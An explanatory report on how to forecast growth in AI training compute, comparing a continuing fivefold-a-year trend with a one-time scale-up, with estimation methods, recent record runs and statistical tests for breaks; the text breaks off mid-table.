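# Extrapolating the growth of AI training compute: continuing trend or one-time scale-up

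## Training compute and the two ways to extend its growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Many forecasts of AI start from this growth because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Forecasters must then assume how fast compute will grow next. They can extend the past growth rate, or they can treat most of the past growth as a one-time move from small training budgets to large ones, after which compute grows only about as fast as chips get cheaper. Over five years, the two assumptions lead to forecasts of compute that differ by a factor of more than 400.

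### Operations, logarithms and doubling times

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. It is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention, because it correlates with both capabilities and risks.

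Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it, mainly in two ways. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. The first method multiplies the number of cards by the peak speed of each (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s), the length of the run in seconds, and the fraction of peak speed reached in practice, which OpenAI assumed was a third. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second method multiplies the number of operations needed to process one image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, which gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

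Estimates for recent models are usually less precise than this. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 90% intervals that range from a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the worst-documented. GPT-4 is in the least precise class because its estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

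Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest known training run of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶. On an ordinary chart, AlexNet and nearly everything that came after it would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies compute by ten, or one order of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm of 10¹⁷ is 17 and that of 10²⁶ is 26, so the chart in effect plots the number of zeros. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year adds the same amount to its logarithm every year, so it appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

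Fivefold growth a year can also be stated as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 5) or as a doubling time of 5.2 months. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it takes 0.3/0.7 of a year. Epoch AI publishes all three figures.

### How the question arose

OpenAI's post of May 2018 started the argument about extrapolation. OpenAI compared AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go in 2017 by playing against itself, and found that training compute had risen 300,000-fold. The doubling time was about 3.5 months in the original wording, as quoted by the forecasting research project AI Impacts, and 3.4 months in later copies of the post. Under Moore's law, by which chips had doubled in power about every two years, compute would have risen only sevenfold over the same period. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that training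 compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, so the faster growth was new and had a fairly clear start.

OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Cost would eventually limit this, but the largest runs at the time used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

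Two months later, Ryan Carey used the same numbers in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) to argue that the growth could not last long. Compute was growing tenfold each year, but the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. On his estimates of what companies or governments could afford, that could continue for between 3.5 and 10 years at most.

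Others disagreed about what the finding implied for AI itself. In *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, the writer recalled first seeing it as a sign that powerful AI was closer than people thought. According to the post, Ben Garfinkel, then Carey's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson. He reasoned that if recent progress had needed such enormous increases in compute, each further increase would probably bring less progress than people had hoped, and the pace could not last anyway.

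The growth continued at a lower rate. Epoch AI's fivefold figure is for frontier models, here meaning language models that were among the five largest by training compute when released. On that trend, compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### The two readings as formulas

Let C(t) stand for the training compute of the largest run at time t, in years. The trend reading, on which past exponential growth is the best guide to future growth, is a straight line on the logarithmic chart:

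log C(t) = a + bt

Here a is the starting level and b is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year, currently 0.7. Epoch AI took this position in 2024, recommending growth of 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for expectations, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Leopold Aschenbrenner took a similar view for the years through 2027. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 "was not a one-time gain", though his count also includes improvements in algorithms.

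The level-shift reading adds a term and lowers the slope:

log C(t) = a + gt + J·s(t)

J is the size of a one-time jump, in orders of magnitude. The function s(t) is the share of the jump that has happened so far, which rises from 0 to 1 by some date T and then stays at 1. After T, training compute grows only at the slow underlying rate g, which depends on price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which makes g about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

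At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training compute grows 10,000-fold in 5.7 years. Cheaper chips would have supplied about a factor of 10 in that time, if the 49% rate also held before 2023. On the level-shift reading, the remaining factor of roughly 1,000 came from one-time changes.

The two formulas can fit past data equally well. If the jump proceeds at a steady pace, its contribution and the slow rate add up to a constant slope, so both formulas give the same straight line until T. Forecasters can test statistically for signs that T has already passed, but a straight trend so far does not rule out a T next year. To judge that, they need other evidence, mainly about where the growth came from and how much further spending can rise.

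Compute keeps growing under both readings. Even if the jump ends in a spending plateau, where spending on the largest runs grows no faster than the economy, the same money buys more computation every year. At 1.49x a year, the largest run doubles in size every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in a little under six. Carey noted in 2018 that Moore's law would keep experiments growing slowly after the fast trend ended.

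In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That is twice the compute of the largest run known at the time, which dates from July 2025. Growth at 1.49x a year, which requires no increase in spending, would reach that level in about April 2027.

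The slow rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's figure comes from twelve quarters of chip sales, weighted by spending, and its 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Price-performance also improved unevenly, by only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with only one such changeover are weak evidence for a rate that a forecaster may want to apply for a decade. Carey's range, in which prices fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, is equivalent to price-performance gains of 1.2x to 1.8x a year.

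### A five-year example

Grok 4 is the natural starting point for the forecasts. xAI released it in July 2025, and training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on public statements from xAI that were often vague, and other developers may have trained something larger without disclosing it. But an error in the starting point scales every forecast by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change.

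| Path after July 2025 | Growth in five years | Largest run in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend reading: 5x a year | 3,125-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Kink to 3x a year | 243-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5x for two more years, then 1.49x | 83-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Kink to 2x a year | 32-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Level shift already complete: 1.49x a year | 7.3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ about 425-fold, and uncertainty about the two growth rates explains very little of that gap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend, 4x to 6x a year, puts the top row between 5 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The interval for price-performance puts the bottom row between 2 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These ranges are far apart, so the choice between the two ways of extending growth affects the result much more than a better estimate of either rate would.

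If chips improve at the same rate on both paths, the 425-fold gap between them is the increase in spending that the trend reading requires. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Multiplying that by 425 gives roughly $210 billion in today's money for a single training run in 2030. Much of the disagreement between the two readings is about whether anyone would spend that much.

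The table includes the middle rows because compute may not follow either formula. A kink is a change in the growth rate without a jump in the level. After a kink to 2x or 3x a year, compute would still grow much faster than chips get cheaper, but much more slowly than it has since 2020. The third row is a level shift that completes in July 2027 instead of July 2025. Those two extra years multiply the final figure by 11, so a forecaster who accepts the level-shift reading still has to estimate when the jump ends.

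Training compute followed an in-between path of this kind after OpenAI's 2018 finding. By Carey's figure, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Tenfold annual growth from there would have led to a run of about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP by July 2025, about 18,000 times Grok 4's training compute. A return to Moore's law would have led to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/210 of Grok 4's. The Moore's law forecast was closer in orders of magnitude, though neither would have been much use. Starting from AlphaGo Zero also makes the Moore's law forecast look more accurate, because that model's training run was unusually large for its time and most of the compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred fit for that reason.

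The trend reading does much better when the forecast starts from 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of that spring, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4x to 5x a year from there implies 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁵. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the data behind the 4x to 5x rate included the models it was meant to predict. Epoch AI concedes that, using only data from before GPT-3, the rate could have been anything from about 3x to 7x, which implies 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2023. The Gemini Ultra estimate still falls within that range, whereas a forecast of a return to Moore's law after GPT-3 would have been about 50 times too low.

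The next kink could come when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot lengthen forever, and Epoch AI thinks overall growth could slow after 2027, when they stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

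## Choosing what to measure

The fivefold rate in the trend reading describes only language models that were among the five largest at release. A forecaster could instead project growth in the single largest run, each company's largest run, the money spent on a run, or a company's total computing use. Recent growth in these series ranges from about 3x to 5x a year, and over five years that difference compounds to a factor of more than ten. Every series also relies on estimates by outsiders, who have less and less published information to work from.

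### Estimating a training run from outside

Training compute is simple to estimate if a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Data is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate.

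Without those figures, outsiders start from the chips and the length of the run, as OpenAI did for AlexNet, and assume a utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. This method gives an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number of chips at a little over 100,000, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the length as 90 to 120 days. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which perform up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.0 × 10²⁷ in 120.

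But the utilisation and precision are assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the 90-day run comes to 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips perform twice as fast, the 120-day run at 40% utilisation comes to 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same hardware reports are therefore consistent with totals that differ almost fourfold.

The number of chips is often a guess too. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The commenter assumes that each company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and could give 300 megawatts of it to one run. That would power 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which the commenter assumes ran for three months at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate would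 halve at 16-bit precision, and none of the inputs comes from a report about the actual runs.

### The latest record

Astra is the best-supported candidate for the largest known run. Its training took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article from October. The article also gives the total as more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-1, so the estimate lies between 9 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. That is nearly twice Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate agrees well with the hardware calculation at 16-bit precision, though both may rely on the same reports about chips.

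Epoch AI's September summary probably listed Grok 4 as the record because it was out of date, not because Epoch AI had judged Astra to be smaller. The same summary listed the largest known data centre as equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI's dashboard now lists one equivalent to 1.5 million.

Mythos may have passed 10²⁷ FLOP before Astra did. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, attributes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to Mythos 5 and possibly to GPT-5.5. That figure exactly matches the one in the comment, so it may not be an independent estimate. Forecasts can reasonably start from about 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, though this could well be off by a factor of two or three.

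### Five series and their growth rates

The first and fourth rates below are calculations from the estimates for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Astra. The others are Epoch AI's.

| Series | Period | Growth a year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | GPT-3 (May 2020) to Astra (September 2026) | 3.6x | 600-fold |
| Top 5 language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5x | 3,100-fold |
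| Top 10 models of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4,200-fold |
| OpenAI's largest run | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Astra | 3x | 240-fold |
| Dollars per run | Current estimate | 3.5x | 530-fold |
| World stock of AI computing power | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 390-fold |

Most forecasts are about the single largest training run, and tracking it requires only one good estimate at a time. But the series stays flat between records, and one mistaken or unusual estimate can distort the whole trend, as AlphaGo Zero did. If the Astra estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the growth rate since GPT-3 could be anywhere from 3.0x to 4.3x a year. Starting from GPT-3 also lowers the rate, because GPT-3 was well ahead of other language models in 2020.

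A running top 5 or top 10 includes every model that was among the five or ten largest at release, which gives more data and makes any one estimate matter less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from 1 to 20 on data up to May 2024 and found fairly stable growth rates. But a model can enter this series without setting a record, so if the leader stands still while rivals catch up, the rivals' models add higher points and the fitted trend keeps rising. Catching up has distorted the data before. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, partly because they started far behind the largest AI systems of other kinds. For the top 10 language models, it grew about 5x a year after they caught up around 2020.

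Tracking companies separately shows whether each one keeps scaling. Epoch AI found growth of about 5x a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x at Meta up to May 2024, but OpenAI's 90% interval was wide, from 3x to 10x, because each company has released few large models. Choosing companies that are prominent today also favours those that scaled fast. The series also misses newcomers such as xAI, which was founded in 2023 and set the record in 2025.

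Cost per run is the measure most directly relevant to the disagreement between the two readings, which is mainly about spending. Growth of 3.5x a year in cost, multiplied by price-performance gains of 1.49x, gives 5.2x a year in compute, close to the trend. But "cost" has several meanings. Infobae's figure for Astra, $500 million to $1 billion, is based on a price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for each chip over the length of the run, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the purchase price of the whole computing cluster, which has grown about 3x a year. A cluster serves many runs over several years, so its purchase price is far higher than the cost of a single run. A forecaster who takes past spending from one measure and a spending ceiling from the other will badly misjudge how much room for growth remains.

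A company's compute stock, or its yearly spending on compute, includes the experiments and failed runs that all the other series leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers use, which differs from what they own because some of them rent most of what they use. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

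Stock figures also include chips that serve customers, so they show what a company could put into a training run, not what it will. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world stock has grown 3.3x a year. If the largest run grew 5x a year, its share of that stock would rise by half every year, which cannot go on indefinitely.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

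The series gave conflicting results for OpenAI in 2025. The company released GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August, and it very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. A language model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then improves its behaviour and skills in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New methods for training "reasoning models" then made post-training so much more productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

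Epoch AI imagines a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models, and OpenAI lacked the time and possibly the data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

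OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of leaked projections. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which would be at most about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 total. The final run is therefore a small part of what a developer spends, and the developer can shrink it without spending less overall.

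Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Both predictions were right if Astra took anything near 10²⁷ FLOP. That would support the view that GPT-5 was a temporary departure from the old pattern. However, Astra only reached the size that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives for a GPT-5 that followed that pattern, and it did so 13 months later.

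### Compute that older counts miss

Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, using compute each time, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. When post-training used only 1% as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out of an estimate made little difference. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pretraining in eight months. Counting only pretraining would then miss half the total.

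Leaving out compute used outside pretraining would not affect the growth rate if its share of the total were constant, but that share has grown. A forecaster who keeps counting only pretraining will therefore see a slowdown that is partly false, and one who switches to total compute halfway through the series will see a false acceleration. The choice also affects how to interpret the latest record. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer after GPT-5's release that he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra does not necessarily prove him wrong, because the published estimate covers all of its training, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

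A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, clearly falls outside training compute, but it still matters because it uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. Transformer quotes an estimate that inference accounts for 44% of OpenAI's compute.

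### Missing disclosures

In 2023, Epoch AI could assign a training compute figure to only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models. Its database also omits unannounced models and records the others only on publication, which may come long after training ends. Details of the training runs are even scarcer. Epoch AI's study of training times had durations for just 38 of the frontier language models released after 2020.

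*Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes how Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses too little for either standard method. This works only if performance closely tracks training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so the method would have ranked their compute in the wrong order. The method is also circular for forecasters who use compute to predict capabilities, because the estimates already depend on capabilities.

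### Fourteen months without a new record

Grok 4 held the known record for training compute from July 2025 until Astra's release in September 2026. Starting from Grok 4, the trend reading implies a run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that September, and the level-shift reading implies 8 × 10²⁶. The estimate for Astra is much closer to the level-shift figure. By December 2026 the two readings imply about 5 × 10²⁷ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if Astra still holds the record, the trend reading is now too high by a factor of five.

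Missing data could explain much of this. The two paths were only about fourfold apart in September, so if the estimate for Astra was three times too low, the correct figure would be near the trend. The company could also have finished a larger run without outsiders knowing.

The record could also have paused while developers waited for new data centres. Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the chips then in use. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, and he told Transformer that tying up close to half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. Only xAI's Colossus was thought large enough to host such a run at one site, and spreading it over several sites is less efficient. Astra fits this account, since OpenAI trained it at a new data centre in Abilene, Texas, on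 100,000 chips that together are about as fast as 250,000 H100s. If capacity arrives in steps like this, it is normal for the record to stay flat for a year or so.

A plateau would look the same for the first year or two. Company-wide spending on compute has kept rising, which is evidence against a general halt, but developers could keep buying chips and still decide to use them for experiments, post-training and inference rather than a larger final training run.

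The next OpenAI run may help distinguish between these explanations. Huang expects it to use 400,000 chips, though Infobae notes that he gave no start date or duration. If the run used the same type of chip as Astra, for the same length of time and at the same utilisation, it would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For a model released in September 2027, that would be more than three times the compute on the level-shift path from Grok 4, but a quarter of what the trend implies.

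## Testing the record for a change of level or slope

The fourteen months between Grok 4 and Astra could be noise or the start of a plateau. Statistical tests can compare steady growth with growth that changes level or slope, and researchers have used them to find several breaks in the history of training compute. The tests work best on breaks several years old. Too few data points follow a break in the past year or two for the tests to detect it, so they can't yet show whether the fast growth has ended.

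### How to fit and compare the curves

A forecaster can fit three curves to the logarithm of training compute, where T is the date of the break:

Steady exponential: log C(t) = a + bt

Kink: log C(t) = a + bt, plus d·(t − T) after T

Jump: log C(t) = a + bt, plus J + d·(t − T) after T

The third curve allows a change in slope, d, as well as a sudden change in level, J. A one-time scale-up spread over several years will look like a kink when it ends, with the slope falling from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.17.

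Piecewise regression fits the second and third curves. The computer tries each possible T, fits a line to the data on either side, and keeps the date that gives the best fit. A curve with a break will always fit at least as well as a straight line because it has more quantities to adjust. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted quantities, n is the number of AI models in the data, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better. With 333 models, each extra quantity adds 5.8 to the BIC, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) treats a BIC difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence.

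Cross-validation instead tests how well a curve predicts data left out of the fit. In the tenfold version, the forecaster splits the data into ten parts, fits the curve to nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Bootstrapping shows how much a result depends on which AI models are in the data. The forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some models repeated and others missing, and refits the curves, typically a thousand times.

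Economists worked on the same problem decades earlier. In 1975, George Box and George Tiao published a method for estimating the effect of an event on a series when the date of the event is known. One of their examples was ozone in Los Angeles, where a new freeway opened and a new fuel rule took effect in 1960. In 1989, Pierre Perron showed that leaving out a break can make temporary shocks look permanent. Earlier tests had suggested that shocks to the American economy never faded. When Perron allowed for a drop in level in 1929 and slower growth after 1973, most of the economic series he tested looked like temporary fluctuations around a stable trend.

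Perron took his break dates from history. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews pointed out in 1992 that the evidence for a break is weaker when the researcher picks the date by looking at the data, because the best of many possible dates will fit fairly well by chance. This applies to training compute, where nearly all the proposed break dates come from the data.

### The jump of 2015 and 2016

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems released since 1952. Until 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, or grew 1.48x a year. This is almost exactly the future growth rate expected under the level-shift reading, 1.49x, so there is a long precedent for growth that slow. After 2010, compute doubled about every six months, with no visible jump in level when the slope changed.

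The researchers found a jump in late 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared and a group of systems from large companies began using far more compute than the rest. The difference is given as 10- to 100-fold in the paper's abstract but as two to three orders of magnitude in its conclusion. Training compute in this group then grew 2.3x a year (95% interval about 1.6x to 3x), doubling every 10 months. Training compute for the other systems kept growing at about 4.3x a year, as it had before 2016.

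This looks like a level shift because a sudden rise came before slower growth, though the slower growth was still well above 1.49x. The rates also imply that the jump was temporary. If most systems grow 4.3x a year and the largest grow 2.3x, a 100-fold gap between them closes in about seven and a half years, around the middle of 2023. On that reading, the large companies reached a level that the rest of the field was on course to reach later.

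The grouping is open to doubt, however. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Systems selected for being unusually large will lie above the rest, so the method creates some of the jump it measures. Two lower thresholds gave similar growth rates, but they have the same problem. The researchers say they are not confident in the distinction and describe an alternative in which a single trend slowed a little after 2017.

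They also analyzed only the systems that set a record when released, which avoids the grouping. After excluding two later versions of AlphaGo, they again found a discontinuity around September 2015. The growth rate was nearly unchanged, with compute doubling every 7.2 months before the discontinuity and every 7.5 months after. But the two periods together included only 16 record-setters, and the paper warns that outliers can easily dominate such a series.

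### Epoch AI's comparison of 2024

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2024 with about three times as many AI models. It fitted the steady exponential, the kink and the jump, along with a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. The table gives the BIC for each fit, with the average squared error from cross-validation in brackets. BIC depends on the number of AI models, so it can be compared only within a row.

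| Series | Steady exponential | Kink | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1,352 (3.27) | 1,358 (3.27) | 1,361 (3.28) |
| Top 10 at release | 239 (0.74) | 201 (0.63) | 195 (0.60) |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 222 (0.53) | 202 (0.51) | 203 (0.54) |
| Top 10 language models | 151 (0.51) | 136 (0.42) | 136 (0.44) |

For all notable models, the steady exponential has the lowest BIC, and adding a break barely changes the prediction error. This result isn't firm, because the kink had a lower BIC than the exponential in 42% of the bootstrap samples and the jump did in 46%. A chi-squared test, which compares how well two curves fit, would reject steady growth at about the 1% level, but the standard version doesn't account for the search for the best break date. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better, though it could not rule out that growth had sped up.

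For the top 10 models, by contrast, adding a kink to the steady exponential lowers the BIC by 38, and adding a jump lowers it by 44. Both curves outperform the steady exponential in every bootstrap sample. The hyperbolic curve does much worse than all three, with a BIC of 276, so there is no sign of accelerating growth among the largest models.

These figures depend heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017. Without them, the improvement from a break halves to about 20, which is still large. The kink then has a slightly lower BIC than the jump, but the difference of 1.7 is insignificant on Lohn's scale. Removing the two systems also raises the kinked fit's growth rate after the break from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Over five years, these rates compound to about 400-fold and 1,300-fold, so two systems out of hundreds change the forecast by a factor of about three.

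Cross-validation supports a break less strongly than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink lowers the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump raises it to 0.54. In Epoch AI's analysis of Google DeepMind's models, a jump likewise lowered the BIC from 186 to 153 but raised the prediction error, so Epoch AI kept the steady exponential. By that standard, the top 10 data narrowly favor a kink but not a jump. BIC may also overstate the evidence for a break because it treats each model as independent evidence, whereas models from one company often share hardware and budget.

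Epoch AI doesn't report which way the fitted jumps go, but the slopes imply that they are drops. With the AlphaGo systems included, growth after the break is 3.3x a year if the lines before and after it have to meet, and 4.4x if they don't. Both versions of the later line have to reach the same recent models, so the steeper one must start lower in 2018. The drop reflects two exceptional systems in 2017 that pulled the earlier line upward, not a cut in developers' budgets.

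### What to do with the AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Zero is left out because most of its compute went into simulated games, and the same reason applies to AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero also appears to have been unusually expensive. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth in training compute had nearly stopped after OpenAI's 2018 post, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used three years earlier. Within two years, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

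A later table from Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of the figure Carey used in 2018, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. The new figures may be lower because they count the training of the network but not the simulated games. On these figures, neither AlphaGo system set a record, and the apparent stall between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 disappears because GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute.

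Counting the games is reasonable because the systems could not have learned without them. But forecasters need to treat other models the same way, and modern language models also generate much of their own training data during reinforcement learning. For the 2024 comparison, the fits without the AlphaGo systems are the better guide because they don't depend on whether forecasters count the games.

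### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI's preferred fit for the top 10 models changes slope in January 2018, with an uncertainty range from October 2016 to August 2019. After the change, training compute grew 4.2x a year. Using only data from before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 6.9x a year.

Epoch AI offers a "compute overhang" as one explanation. Until about 2018, machine learning experiments were small relative to the available computing power, so once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly with existing hardware. Going much beyond 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation and lacks the information to identify the cause.

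If the explanation is right, the overhang was a one-time gain that ran out, which is consistent with the level-shift reading. Training compute still grew about 4x a year afterward, because companies began to pay for dedicated clusters.

Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for slower growth among large models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running very large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The shortage came too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018. The other three could apply at any time, including now.

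The trend for language models also has a kink, in June 2020, with a range from April 2019 to December 2021. For this series, cross-validation supports a break as clearly as BIC does. A single exponential fitted to the top 10 language models gives growth of 10x a year, while the kinked fit slows to 5x a year after the break. The break marks the point when language models finished catching up with other AI systems, which was also a one-time gain.

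Lohn independently found a slowdown in December 2023. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and a kinked line fit them better than a straight one, by 32 points of BIC. He also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He took this as a sign that rising costs were making companies reluctant to spend more, and thought it unlikely that anyone could continue the trend of the 2010s.

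He was right that growth had slowed from the pace of the 2010s. But Google released Gemini Ultra in the month of his report, and Grok 4, released 19 months later, used ten times as much compute, which is growth of about 4.3x a year. The statistical evidence for a change of slope was good, but it gave little reason to expect growth to slow further.

### How long a plateau takes to detect

Suppose training compute had been growing 5x a year and then slowed to 1.49x a year, the rates Epoch AI currently gives for training compute and for chip performance per dollar. After one year, compute would be log₁₀(5) − log₁₀(1.49), or 0.53 orders of magnitude, below the 5x trend. If individual models typically lie within a factor of two of the trend line, a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude, the gap is 1.75 standard deviations after one year and 3.5 after two. If growth had continued at 5x,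 ordinary scatter would put a model at least that far below the trend about once in 25 cases after one year, but only about once in 4,000 after two.

The wait is longer if the slowdown is smaller or the scatter is wider. Each cell in the table gives the distance from the 5x trend in standard deviations.

| Growth after the break | Typical scatter | One year | Two years | Three years |
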